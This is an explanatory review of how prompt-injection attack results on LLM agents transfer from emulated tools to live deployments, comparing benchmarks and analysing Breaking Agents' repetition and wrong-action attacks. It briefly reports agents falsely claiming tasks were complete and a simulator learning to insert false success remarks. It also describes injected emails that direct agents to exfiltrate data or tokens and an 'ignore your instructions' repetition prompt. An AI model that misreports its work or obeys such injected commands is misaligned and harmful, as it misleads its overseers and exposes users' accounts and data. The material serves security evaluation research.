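# How attack results on LLM agents carry over from emulated tools to deployed systems

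## Agents, attacks and the four kinds of test environment

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line, and reading what they return. People now connect agents to mailboxes, code repositories and payment accounts. This access makes agents worth attacking, because a stranger who gets an agent to read their text may be able to direct what it does. Researchers measure the danger by running batches of attacks and counting how many succeed. In many of these tests, a second language model or some fairly simple code stands in for the real mailbox or bank.

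Such a test measures how often attacks succeed against an agent in simulated surroundings. A deployed system is an agent in actual use, with its users, credentials and safeguards. Whether the measured success rate also applies to a deployed system depends on how much of the test was real and how the testers decided that an attack had worked.

### The agent loop

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into four parts. The core is the language model. Planning is the structured prompting that guides the model's choice of next step. In ReAct, a common planning scheme, the model checks at each stage whether its previous action was a good one. Tools are outside programs that the agent can call. Memory holds earlier conversation and actions, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The software around these parts, called the harness, builds the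 model's prompt, runs its tool calls and sets its permissions.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) formalize the loop in *LivePI*. At step t, the agent's context Cₜ contains the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own messages and proposed actions so far, and everything the environment has returned. The harness turns the context into a model input, xₜ = Γ(Cₜ), and the model proposes an action, uₜ = Π(xₜ). A plain answer goes to the user, while a tool call goes to a gate, which allows it, blocks it or holds it for human approval. Only an allowed call reaches the tool, whose output joins the context for step t + 1.

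The agent is supposed to obey the developer's rules and the user's request. Material from the environment can come from anyone, and the model receives all three as text.

### Prompt injection and the attack success rate

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection to language models' lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. An agent may therefore follow an instruction that an attacker has written into the data. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's input, for instance to override the developer's rules. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. Indirect injection lets an outsider act with the user's accounts and permissions. The target command is the action specified in the injected text.

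Studies usually summarize a batch of attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the number of attempts counted as successful divided by the total number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the attacker's content affected what the agent did (A = 1) and the attacker's concrete goal was achieved (M = 1), so each attempt scores A × M. The first condition excludes mistakes that the attack didn't cause. Other studies define success differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks aim to make agents malfunction, count every task that the attacked agent fails to complete as a success.

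### One poisoned email in four environments

Suppose a user asks an agent to read and answer the five latest emails. An attacker sent one of them, and its text contains a target command to summarise the recent inbox and send the summary to an outside address.

The easiest place to try this is an emulator, a simulator in which a language model invents each tool's output. Zhang and colleagues used ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. When the agent calls the mail tool, a second language model writes the reply, following templates that specify the tool's inputs and outputs. No program stores a mailbox, so the replies to different calls agree only if the second model keeps them consistent. The agent's reasoning is real, but the second model invents the inbox and its contents. If the agent sends the summary, the second model writes a confirmation, but nothing leaves the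 machine. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, a language model also scores the episode against informal criteria.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) notes in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* that ToolEmu was originally meant to test for the mistakes agents make when instructions are underspecified, with no adversary involved. To stage the poisoned email in ToolEmu, a tester would have to pass the attacker's text through the emulating model. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that the injection might fool that model too, or hijack the model that does the scoring, so a recorded success could be partly due to the test setup. Emulation could also overstate attack success because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, real tools may have safety precautions that the emulator does not reproduce.

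*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that runs only a small part of each episode, so little has to be invented at test time. The test begins as if the agent had already called the mail tool. The agent receives a prepared response with the attacker's text inserted in a field that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of a message. GPT-4 drafted the response templates in advance from ToolEmu's catalogue of 330 tools, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Combining each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases.

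The test scores the agent's next tool calls. If the attacker wants immediate harm, such as an unlocked door, the attack succeeds as soon as the agent's parsed output contains a call to the harmful tool. Data theft, as in the email example, takes two steps. The agent must first call the tool that fetches the private data, which GPT-4 then invents, and must then call a tool that sends the data to the attacker. The test executes neither call. Because a parser does the scoring, injected text cannot manipulate it, but the score records only the calls the agent tries to make, not their effects. It also doesn't measure whether the agent would have opened the poisoned message, and Zhan and colleagues exclude malformed outputs from their main figure.

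AgentDojo simulates the whole episode in code. Its workspace environment has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, stored as objects that tools can read and change. The agent has to choose which tools to use. When it requests recent mail, a hand-written function returns the contents of the inbox object, including the attacker's text in a marked placeholder. When it sends the summary, another function updates the mailbox, and later calls return the updated version. The researchers wrote the dummy messages by hand or generated them with language models and then inspected them.

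A security function, also in code, decides the outcome by checking whether the final state meets the attacker's goal. AgentDojo's first version combined 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations. According to the same paper, AgentDojo also runs a control in which the agent gets each attacker goal as an ordinary user task, which shows whether it could carry out the goal at all. The US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, an entry in a public library of evaluations.

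Zhao and colleagues ran the email case on a live test deployment, which is a working agent with real tools on accounts and machines that the testers control. They rented a server and installed OpenClaw, an agent that can use its host machine's shell, files and messaging. They gave it a Gmail test account, three chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The poisoned message sits in a real Gmail inbox. The agent fetches it through its mail tool, and the harness passes the text to the model labelled as tool output. If the agent obeys the message, it sends an email. The user's personal files are still synthetic, and a script recreates them before every run. The user's request is a fixed sentence. A language model, GPT-5.3, judges success from the full trace. Where the goal has a concrete side effect, the researchers also check the sent mail, the transaction records or the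 changed security settings.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related environment, OpenClaw-IPI, in which tools also execute against live state. It uses the execution record to verify that an attack succeeded, including the action, its target and the fields it wrote, and ignores the agent's own account. Runs that fail because of infrastructure problems count as failed attacks, which can only lower the ASR.

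Moving from AgentDojo to a live deployment adds everything between a tool call and its effect. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulated mailbox can record an attempt to send a message but may miss the account's contacts and attachments, its authorisation and the actual delivery. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) lists the equivalents for agents that review code: the sandbox around the agent's commands, the credentials on the machine and the rules for network traffic. These can stop an attack even after the model has complied with it, but they can also help an attack if real software leaves a credential somewhere that no simulator designer thought to include.

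### Why researchers emulate

Given these gaps, the case for emulation is practical. Zhang and colleagues explain that many commercial tool interfaces require business subscriptions that individual researchers often can't afford, and that testing exchanges between several parties requires several accounts. With the emulator they could run 144 test cases over 36 toolkits and more than 300 tools, but they built only two working agents.

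Other studies show similar savings. Zhan and colleagues evaluated 30 agents on their fixed responses. Owiredu-Ashley scored 410 AgentDojo episodes for less than 15 dollars in model charges. Zhao and colleagues, who had to maintain a server and a set of live accounts, ran 169 cases on each of five models. Hand-coded environments also require manual work, because somebody must write each task and each check. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by a language model scales better, and they name this manual work as an obstacle to enlarging AgentDojo.

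The other reason is safety, since a simulated bank transfer moves no money, while anyone testing a live system has to own whatever an attack might damage. Isbarov and colleagues created, owned and deleted every repository they attacked, and paid for the computing time themselves. Live results are also harder to repeat because model versions and platform behaviour change outside the testers' control.

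### Four claims about transfer

People who say that a simulator result carries over to a real system may mean any of four things. The simplest is that attacks succeed at the same rate on both, so if 30% succeed in the simulator, about 30% succeed on the real system. An operator needs this claim to be true to estimate a deployment's risk from simulator results.

A weaker claim is that the ranking is the same. Suppose three models have an ASR of 60%, 30% and 10% in an emulator and 20%, 10% and 3% in deployment. The emulated rates are about three times too high, but the models are still in the right order, which is enough for choosing among them. The same applies to rankings of attacks. But a ranking can change even within the same environment. In the live tests of Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex was more vulnerable than GLM-5 to injected emails (20% against 6%) and less vulnerable to injected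 local documents (34% against 50%). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on AgentDojo to see whether comparative conclusions hold across evaluation conditions.

The most demanding claim is that each attack case has the same outcome in a simulator and on a real system. Testing it takes a paired test, which runs the same case in both settings and compares the outcomes. Attack success rates can be equal in the two settings even when individual cases have different outcomes, as six invented cases show.

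| Case | Target command in the email | Emulator | Live test deployment | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward an inbox summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
| 2 | Send a tax file | Succeeds | Fails | The emulator invents the file; the real disk has none |
| 3 | Transfer money | Succeeds | Fails | The real bank requires a second approval |
| 4 | Send a stored access token | Fails | Succeeds | The emulator returns an empty folder; the real one holds the token |
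| 5 | Share the calendar with an outsider | Fails | Succeeds | The emulator invents an error message; the real calendar accepts |
| 6 | Delete the inbox | Fails | Fails | None |

The ASR is 50% in both columns, but the outcomes match in only two of the six cases. Cases 4 and 5 are false clearances, where the attack fails in the emulator but succeeds on the real system. An operator who used the emulator to decide which vulnerabilities to fix would work on cases 2 and 3 and miss cases 4 and 5.

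In general, if attacks succeed at the same rate p in both settings over the same n cases, the number that succeed in both can range from the larger of 0 and (2p − 1)n up to pn. At p = 30%, the two settings can agree on as few as 40% of cases. At p = 10%, they agree on at least 80% even if no attack succeeds in both, so when attacks rarely succeed, high agreement is weak evidence that the same attacks work in both settings. Isbarov and colleagues found a real result close to the invented table. AgentDojo predicted 12 successes in 69 cases and live runs produced 14, with only 4 in common, though most of the underlying tasks depended on features that simulators lack.

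The remaining claim is that a safeguard lowers the ASR by as much on the real system as it does in the simulator. The reduction has to be defined as either relative or absolute, because a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 20% to 5% are equal in relative terms but not in absolute terms. A simulator can also show no benefit from a defence that works on the real system. Isbarov and colleagues stopped three of nine live attacks by changing one setting, so that a routine step no longer left an access token on disk. In a simulator with no such token, attacks that depend on it fail with or without the change, so the measured benefit is zero.

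A benchmark can also miss attacks that succeed. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence on AgentDojo that withholds dangerous tools from the agent, and the ASR fell from 40% to 0%. In one episode, however, the agent no longer had its email tool but passed on the attacker's content by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded the episode as a successful defence.

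## One attack tested on emulated agents and on two working agents

*Breaking Agents* is one of the few studies that tried the same attacks on emulated and real tools. Zhang and colleagues attacked many emulated agents and two working agents they built themselves, and the working agents failed more often. The researchers attribute part of the difference to who wrote the attacks, but several other things also differed between the two settings.

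The study used language models from 2023 (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude-2), so its success rates can't be used to estimate those of current agents. Its design is still worth examining because anyone who compares an emulator with a real system faces the same problems.

### Making an agent malfunction

Most earlier attacks on agents aimed at overt harm, such as transferring a user's money. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such commands are easy to recognise and that a bank would ask for further authorisation. They instead borrowed an idea from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it is unusable. Their attacker tries to make the agent fail at its task without taking any action that looks dangerous. The attacker can't see how the agent is built but knows some of its functions, such as an email agent's ability to send mail.

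The attack has two forms. In the repetition attack, also called an infinite loop, the agent repeats an action until it reaches the maximum number of steps its harness allows. Agents sometimes get stuck like this without any attacker, and the attack makes it more likely. In the wrong-action attack, the agent carries out a specific harmless action unrelated to the user's task.

Both forms mainly use prompt injection, with the attacker's text after the user's request. The repetition attack uses one fixed sentence that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and keep repeating its last action. The wrong-action attack uses a similar sentence with a gap for a target command, which someone has to write for each case.

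To see whether these attacks are hard to spot, the researchers asked the agent's own language model whether a text was harmful or broke usage rules. It flagged 90% of the direct-harm instructions they borrowed from INJECAGENT and all of the data-theft instructions, but none of their own repetition or wrong-action texts. When they asked about deliberate malfunction instead, the model still flagged no wrong-action attacks, but it caught the repetition attack in 20% of full prompts. This check involves no tools, so its results don't depend on the emulator.

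### The emulated batch and the two working agents

The emulated tests used the 144 ToolEmu cases. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo by default, and a longer-context version of the same model simulated the tool outputs. GPT-4 wrote the target commands for the wrong-action attack. Its prompt contained the user's task, a list of the available tools, and instructions to pick the most irrelevant tool and write a command for it.

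The researchers built the two working agents with LangChain, a popular software library for agents. One manages a Gmail account through Google's own interface, using LangChain's Gmail toolkit. The toolkit has five tools, for creating drafts, sending messages, searching, and fetching single messages or whole threads. The other analyses and edits CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text, using predefined Python functions. After checking that the agents worked on ordinary jobs such as answering customer complaints, the researchers chose a set of tasks and wrote an irrelevant target command for each by hand.

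In both settings, the agent decided at the end of each run whether it had solved the task, based on the tool outputs it had seen. The failure rate is the share of tasks the agent judged unsolved.

The study has two versions, which define the attack success rate (ASR) differently. In the 2024 version, the ASR is the failure rate under attack. Zhang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. There, the ASR is the failure rate under attack minus the baseline failure rate. The main results are the same in both versions, so the repetition attack on emulated agents has an ASR of 59.4% under the older definition and 44.1% under the newer one. Zhang and colleagues also state in the published version that every result is an average of ten runs.

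### Results in the two settings

These are the failure rates under prompt injection, with GPT-3.5-Turbo running the emulated agents.

| Agents | Where the attack arrives | No attack | Repetition | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated batch | User's request | 15.3% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Working Gmail agent | User's request | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| Working CSV agent | User's request | 0% | 85% | 90% |
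| Working Gmail agent | Incoming email | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Working CSV agent | Data file | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attack arrived in the user's request, both forms were much more effective against the working agents than against the emulated ones. The wrong-action attack's success rate on the working agents was about three times the 26.4% measured in the emulator.

The attacks succeed less often when they arrive in the emails or files the agent reads. For the Gmail agent, the researchers combined 20 email templates with 20 target commands. The repetition attack's success rate dropped from 90% to 20%, while the wrong-action attack's rate fell by only 15 percentage points. For the CSV agent, they placed the attacker's text in column headers, in the first and last entries, and in files that contained nothing else, and the agent carried on with its task every time. They suspect that an agent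 built to understand messages is more susceptible to commands in the text it reads than an agent built to calculate.

The ranking of the two attacks doesn't carry over reliably either. Repetition does much better than the wrong-action attack in the emulator and somewhat better on the Gmail agent, but much worse when the attack arrives by email. On the CSV agent, the wrong-action attack leads by five percentage points, which would be one case if there were 20.

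In both settings, a plain instruction to do something else was much more effective than distorting the user's request. The researchers distorted requests by paraphrasing them (SCPN), swapping characters (VIPER) or appending a string of text computed to mislead a model (GCG). Paraphrasing and character swaps caused no failures on the working agents and no increase over the baseline on the emulated GPT-3.5-Turbo agents. GCG raised the emulated failure rate by 0.2 points and produced failure rates of 9% and 3% on the two working agents.

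### Correcting for tasks that fail anyway

The emulated agents failed 15.3% of their tasks with nobody attacking them, and the working agents failed none. Part of the 59.4% and the 26.4% therefore has nothing to do with the attack. Let b be the baseline failure rate, F the failure rate under attack (the ASR in the 2024 sense), and a the share of otherwise successful tasks that the attack ruins. If every task that fails without the attack also fails with it, then

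F = b + (1 − b)a, and so a = (F − b)/(1 − b).

In the emulator, this correction gives (0.594 − 0.153)/0.847, or about 52%, for the repetition attack and about 13% for the wrong-action attack. The rates for the working agents don't change, because their baseline is zero. The correction makes the difference between the settings larger.

The formula assumes that an attack never makes a task succeed when it would otherwise have failed, which may not always be true. Paraphrased requests led to slightly fewer failures than the originals (14.2%), so the formula gives paraphrasing a negative success rate. Random variation could easily explain such a small difference, but a paraphrase might also make an unclear request clearer.

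If the attack instead made the agent succeed at every task it would otherwise have failed, every failure under attack would be on a task the agent could otherwise do. Then a = F/(1 − b), which is 70% for repetition and 31% for the wrong action. No real attack is likely to reach these upper limits, and they are still below the rates on the working agents, so the different baselines can't explain the gap. The correction doesn't account for differences between the remaining tasks, though, and an agent may be more or less easily distracted from an easy task it has mastered than from a hard one.

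### How many cases the working agents ran

Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of tasks behind each figure for the working agents. They mention 20 test cases for one variant of the attack, and nearly all the percentages are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 cases. The exceptions are the 9% and 3% for GCG, which single runs of 20 cases can't produce. Ten runs of each case could, since 18 and 6 failures in 200 runs give those percentages.

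If the 90% for repetition on the Gmail agent means 18 successes in 20, its exact 95% interval (the Clopper-Pearson method) runs from 68% to 99%. The emulator's 59.4% on 144 cases has an interval of roughly 51% to 67%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on the Gmail agent, although the two intervals nearly overlap. The interval for the CSV agent's 85% starts at 62% and does overlap with the emulator's. Repeating each case ten times would reduce the randomness within a case, but the researchers would still have only 20 different tasks, which they picked themselves.

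Each working agent had no failures in 20 trials, but its real baseline failure rate could still be as high as 17%, so neither was demonstrably more reliable than the emulated agents. Pooling the two agents gives no failures in 40 trials, which lowers the limit to 9%. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison, because even a 17% baseline would only lower the Gmail agent's corrected repetition rate from 90% to 88%.

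### Who wrote the target command

The two attacks were 33 points apart in the emulator, but only 15 points apart on the Gmail agent and five points apart in the opposite direction on the CSV agent. Zhang and colleagues write that the narrower gap is "likely due to the handcrafted incorrect functions for each test case", whereas a language model generated the ones in the emulator. "Functions" here means the actions requested in the injected text, not the agent's tools. They don't explain why the working agents failed more often overall.

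The repetition attack uses the same fixed sentence in every case, yet its corrected rate rose from 52% in the emulator to 90% and 85% on the two working agents. Differences in who wrote the target commands can't explain this rise, because the repetition attack has no target command. Something else made the working agents easier to disrupt, and it may have helped the wrong-action attack too.

A rough calculation puts a limit on the effect of authorship. On the Gmail agent, the corrected wrong-action rate rose by 62 points and the repetition rate by 38. If whatever caused the 38-point rise added as much to the wrong-action rate, authorship accounts for at most the other 24 points. The same subtraction for the CSV agent leaves 44 points. Adding percentages is crude when a rate is near its ceiling, so it is safer to repeat the calculation with odds (the chance of success divided by the chance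 of failure). Moving from the emulator to the Gmail agent multiplied the odds of a successful repetition attack by about eight. The same factor would raise the wrong-action rate from 13% to 56%, but the observed rate was 75%. For the CSV agent, the same method predicts 44%, but the observed rate was 90%.

With 20 cases, an observed 75% has a confidence interval of 51% to 91%, which includes the predicted 56%. The Gmail results are therefore not clear evidence that the handcrafted commands were better. Explaining the CSV results does require another cause that affects only the wrong-action attack, and the handcrafted commands are a plausible one.

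It is less clear why a handcrafted command would work better. Relevance may be one reason, since GPT-4 was told to choose the most irrelevant action available, and later work suggests that this is a handicap. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of goals planted in a model's context, reports that such a goal has far more influence when it is close in meaning to the user's request (*Hidden in Memory*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues similarly think that, in messages between agents, a relevant command triggers an action more easily than an order to repeat something. But their handcrafted commands were also irrelevant to the tasks, so relevance may not explain why they differed from GPT-4's.

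Newer benchmarks instruct the generating model very differently. In *PIArena* (2026), GPT-5 writes the attacker's tasks to fit the user's instruction and its context. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) goes further and generates targets that keep part of the agent's legitimate behaviour and deviate from the rest. A language model also assigns these targets a higher probability given the task. A weak result for GPT-4's 2024 commands therefore doesn't show that generated commands are weak in general.

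Handcrafting may also involve trial and error, since a person who sees a command fail can reword it. *Breaking Agents* doesn't report whether this happened. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much revision helps a newer kind of repetition attack, which persuades an agent that its work is unfinished. They tested eight agents on 60 tasks, keeping the simulated tools the same and changing only how the attack text was written. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took more than twice its usual number of steps.

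Attacks using a strategy picked at random from ten hand-designed ones succeeded in 56.6% of cases. When GPT-4o wrote the text with little guidance, the rate was 62.3%. The best hand-designed strategy for each agent, chosen from earlier results, reached 71.7%. A program that profiles the agent and has GPT-4o write and revise the text reached 86.3%, and it lost 6.2 points when the researchers removed its revisions within an attempt. These figures concern the wording of a whole injection, and the target command is only one part of it. They show that changing the attack text can shift the success rate by about 30 points with the same tools, and that a model can write both mediocre attacks and the strongest ones tested.

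### What else changed between the settings

The most obvious difference between the emulated and working agents is their tools, and the mixture of tools also changed. Some emulated toolkits were much easier to attack than others. The repetition attack succeeded against all five emulated agents that used Twilio, a messaging service. The number of toolkits per agent doesn't seem to matter, since emulated agents with a single toolkit failed 60% of tasks under attack, almost the same rate as emulated agents overall.

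The batch also included emulated agents with a Gmail toolkit. Zhang and colleagues plot each toolkit's average failure rate under the repetition attack, but they don't compare the emulated Gmail agents with the working one. That comparison, the closest their data allow, would rule out the mixture of toolkits as an explanation, although the tasks would still differ.

Task selection could explain much of the difference in results. The emulated cases came from ToolEmu's tests of underspecified instructions, whereas the researchers chose the working agents' tasks themselves, after checking that the agents could do that kind of work. This could push the result either way, because clear, simple tasks give an agent fewer reasons to fail without being attacked, but an agent that readily follows instructions may also obey the attacker's sentence.

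The choice of language model has a large effect even within the emulator. Under the repetition attack, emulated agents failed 32.1% of tasks with GPT-4 and 88.1% with Claude-2. After correction for their baselines, these rates are about 25% and 87%, so changing the model can produce a bigger gap than the one between emulated and working agents. *Breaking Agents* names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the default but doesn't specify which model the two working agents used.

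The harness matters especially for the repetition attack, which works only if the agent reaches a limit on its steps. LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations* demonstrates such a limit with a prompt that pushes an agent to keep calling a tool that doesn't exist. The harness ends the run and returns a message that the agent has reached its limit on iterations or time. An agent that would have recovered after a few wasted steps fails its task if the limit is low, but might finish, at greater cost, if the limit is high. *Breaking Agents* gives no limit for either setting. Deployed systems may not enforce a limit either, and the threat model in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) allows for limits on steps, retries and time that are missing, disabled or only partly applied.

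Finally, the agents graded themselves. Zhang and colleagues inspected all the cases without an attack and about a tenth of those with one, and found false-positive rates of 1.3% and 2.1%. These rates are too small to explain gaps of 30 points or more. But the published version doesn't report them by setting, and an agent that judges from real tool outputs may make different mistakes from one that judges from invented ones. In the live tests of *Agents of Chaos*, some agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't.

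The failure rate also measures only whether the user's task failed, not whether the attacker got what they wanted. An attack doesn't count as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's action and then finishes the user's task, but it does count if the agent fails for an unrelated reason. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes attacks through an agent's tools that leave the final answer correct but make the run far more expensive, and a task failure rate would miss most of them. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting steps, but this means their success rates can't be compared with those in *Breaking Agents*.

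### An experiment to separate the causes

*Breaking Agents* tested generated commands with emulated tools and handcrafted commands with real tools. It did not test generated commands with real tools or handcrafted commands with emulated tools, so readers can't tell whether a difference in results comes from how the commands were written or from the tools. The table shows the results of the wrong-action attack after the baseline correction.

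| Author of the target command | Emulated tools | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | Not tested |
| A researcher | Not tested | 75% (Gmail), 90% (CSV) |

To fill the table, a tester would pick one agent, say the Gmail agent, and list tasks that it can attempt in both settings. Each task gets one target command from GPT-4 and one from a person, and the tester runs both commands with emulated tools and with real ones. The language model, the step limit and the attacker's surrounding sentence stay fixed. A script, not the agent, should judge whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the target command. The person has to write their commands in advance, because rewording them after watching the real agent would give the attack an advantage with the real tools.

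If the difference in results depends only on who wrote the commands, handcrafted commands will do about as well in the emulator as on the real account, and GPT-4's commands will do badly in both. If it depends only on the tools and their surroundings, handcrafted and generated commands will do about equally well, and both will do better on the real account. The causes may interact. For instance, handcrafted commands might beat generated ones only on real tools, because the person writing them knows what a Gmail account can do and the emulator accepts almost any plausible call. The size of the interaction is the advantage of handcrafted commands on real tools minus their advantage on emulated tools.

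The same tasks should also run with no attack, as a baseline for each setting, and with the repetition attack, as a control. The repetition attack's text never changes, so a difference in its rate between settings must come from the setting. A further comparison could have GPT-4 write relevant commands as well as irrelevant ones, to show whether who or what wrote the commands matters when relevance is equal.

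A pilot with 20 tasks would take only 20 runs per agent for each missing combination. A firm answer would take more runs. If each combination uses separate tasks, a tester needs about 93 cases per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%, and about twice as many to detect an interaction of the same size. Using the same tasks in all four combinations should reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

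### Whether emulation suits malfunction attacks

Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacks are better suited to testing in an emulator than attacks with harmful goals, because a malfunction doesn't depend on the safeguards that an emulator leaves out. The attacks disturb the agent's reasoning, which an emulator doesn't replace. They conclude that the emulator's results should closely match those of real implementations.

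Xu and colleagues defend their simulated tools in a similar way. They see no need for real tools because they measure changes in the agent's behaviour, not the accuracy of its answers. They add that unreachable pages, login barriers and rate limits on real services would make it hard to isolate the effect of the attack. That is a good reason to simulate when comparing attacks, but a weaker one when predicting what happens in deployment, where the agent meets the same obstacles. A rate limit could cut a loop short, and an unreachable page could give the agent another reason to try again.

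The argument is most convincing for the agent's first step, when the attacker's sentence is already in the user's request and no tool has returned anything. If the agent's prompt is the same in both settings, its choice is the same too. Later choices also depend on the tools, because an agent that follows ReAct reads each output before it chooses its next action. A repetition attack has to keep working through many such choices. A real mailbox will usually return the same search results each time, whereas an emulating model may vary them or invent an error. Either could affect whether the agent detects that it is repeating itself.

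The researchers ran their more elaborate attacks, in which one compromised agent passes the attack on to others, only on the working agents. The 2024 version of the study explains that an emulator produces the outputs one would expect from a tool, with no guarantee that the real tool would react in the same way. When a Gmail agent received the attack from another Gmail agent, the failure rates were 30% for repetition and 50% for the wrong action. When it received information from a CSV agent under the attacker's control, they were 80% and 75%. Although the CSV agent had ignored every attack planted in its own files, it could still pass an attack to an agent that would follow it.

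The two positions are compatible only if tool outputs matter between agents but hardly matter within a single agent's run, which *Breaking Agents* doesn't test. Its repetition rates differ by more than 30 points between the settings, although the results should closely match. But the tasks also changed, and perhaps the harness did too, which could have caused the difference even if the emulator had no faults.

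Even if the argument holds, it covers only attacks placed in the user's own request, as all the attacks on emulated agents were. The rates for indirect injection through emails and data files, which range from 0% to 60%, come only from the two working agents.

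## How faithfully generated and handwritten tools stand in for real ones

An emulator can predict how well attacks will work on a real agent only if its invented tool outputs lead the agent to act as real ones would. *Breaking Agents* argued that this matters little for malfunction attacks but did not compare emulated outputs with real ones. Later studies send the same call to a real tool and a substitute and compare the responses. Most of these studies aimed to provide cheap environments for training or testing agents rather than to study attacks, so their accuracy figures don't translate directly into an attack success rate.

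Developers build substitute tools in three main ways. They can prompt a general language model to invent each response, as in ToolEmu. They can train a model on recorded exchanges with real services. Or they can use code, written by a person or a language model, that keeps its own records, as in AgentDojo.

### One call in three substitutes

Suppose the poisoned email works and the agent tries to send the inbox summary to the attacker. A real mail service checks that the agent's access token allows sending and that the address is well formed. It then delivers the message, puts a copy in the sent folder, and assigns an identifier and a time. If it refuses the call, it returns a specific error code, which may help the agent correct its request.

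When an agent sends a message through an emulated tool, the model prompted to emulate it usually writes a confirmation. There is no token to check, so the send succeeds even if the real account lacks permission, unless the prompt describes the account's permissions and the model applies them. The model may also omit the message when the agent later opens the sent folder. If the model refuses the call, it may invent a generic error with no useful information.

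A model trained on recorded traffic is more likely to return the right fields in the right format. But the recordings omit what the service stored and what the caller was allowed to do, so the model can still lose a sent message or allow a call that the caller lacks permission to make. If most of the recorded calls succeeded, the model will also tend to predict success.

In the coded version, a sent message always appears in the sent folder because the tools share one stored mailbox. The code checks permissions only if its author wrote that check, and it returns only the errors the author anticipated.

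### Models trained on recorded traffic

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained MirrorAPI, a version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, using data from RapidAPI, a marketplace of web services. Language models wrote 200 requests for each available API (the interface through which programs call a service), and the researchers recorded the real responses. After filtering the data and adding some synthetic examples, they had 95,272 request-response pairs from 7,437 APIs.

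BLEU measures how many word sequences a simulated response shares with the recorded one, and 100 is a perfect match. MirrorAPI, a simulator trained on recorded API responses, scored between 74 and 86 on APIs from its training data, but only 36 on successful calls to APIs it had never seen. GPT-4o, working from the documentation, scored 13 on the same unseen APIs. Recorded traffic therefore helps most with tools that the tester can already call, and a tester with an unrecorded in-house tool should expect a score closer to 36. Because BLEU measures wording, a response can score well and still have the wrong value in the field that matters.

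On failed calls to unseen APIs, MirrorAPI scored 90 and GPT-4o scored 11. The prompted GPT-4o evidently doesn't reproduce the wording of real services' errors. But Guo and colleagues had removed most failed calls from MirrorAPI's training data, keeping about 10,000 that involved missing or incorrect parameters. They acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't model connection failures. It also receives only the current request and the documentation, so earlier calls can't affect its response.

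The researchers then ran agents on 158 user requests with real APIs, with MirrorAPI and with GPT-4o as the simulator. The agents solved about as many requests with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs, and markedly fewer with GPT-4o. The researchers had dropped requests for which a real API wasn't working, so the comparison covers only working APIs. An agent that can't finish ordinary tasks in a poor emulator, as happened more often with GPT-4o, will probably fail at some of the attacker's tasks too. That would lower the ASR for attacks such as data theft and raise it for attacks that only need the agent to fail.

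*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two simulators that take earlier exchanges into account. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to services. To test them, the team had GPT-5.2 compare each predicted response with the real one for 2,170 recorded steps and rate the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

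The larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, a general model not trained as a simulator, averaged 58.3. Specialised training thus gave almost no advantage over a strong general model, unlike in the earlier comparison with GPT-4o. The two scored 68 and 70 on MCP tools, while no model scored above 38 on web search. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct responses.

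The rating rules are also too lenient for testing attacks. The output of a calculation must match exactly, but files and software already on the machine only have to be plausible, since no simulator could predict them. Attacks often depend on such details. For example, a command to steal a stored access token can succeed only if the disk holds one. A judge following these rules could give full marks to a folder listing whether or not it included an invented token.

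According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, agents trained in its simulator improve less if the simulator lacks a detailed description of the starting state, and errors in the first response carry over into later ones. Because a language model awarded the scores during the simulator's own training, the simulator also learned to insert false remarks that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The team added rule-based checks and stricter scoring instructions to counter this. In an attack test, such a remark could cause a failed attack to be recorded as a success.

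### Correct messages and wrong records

An agent sees only the message a tool returns, but later calls depend on the records behind it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well a model predicts each. It used 400 calls from 167 coded environments, such as a fund management system and a login service. For each call, the model received the complete records, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict both the message and the changes to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. This task is much easier than ordinary emulation, where the model has neither the code nor a full set of records.

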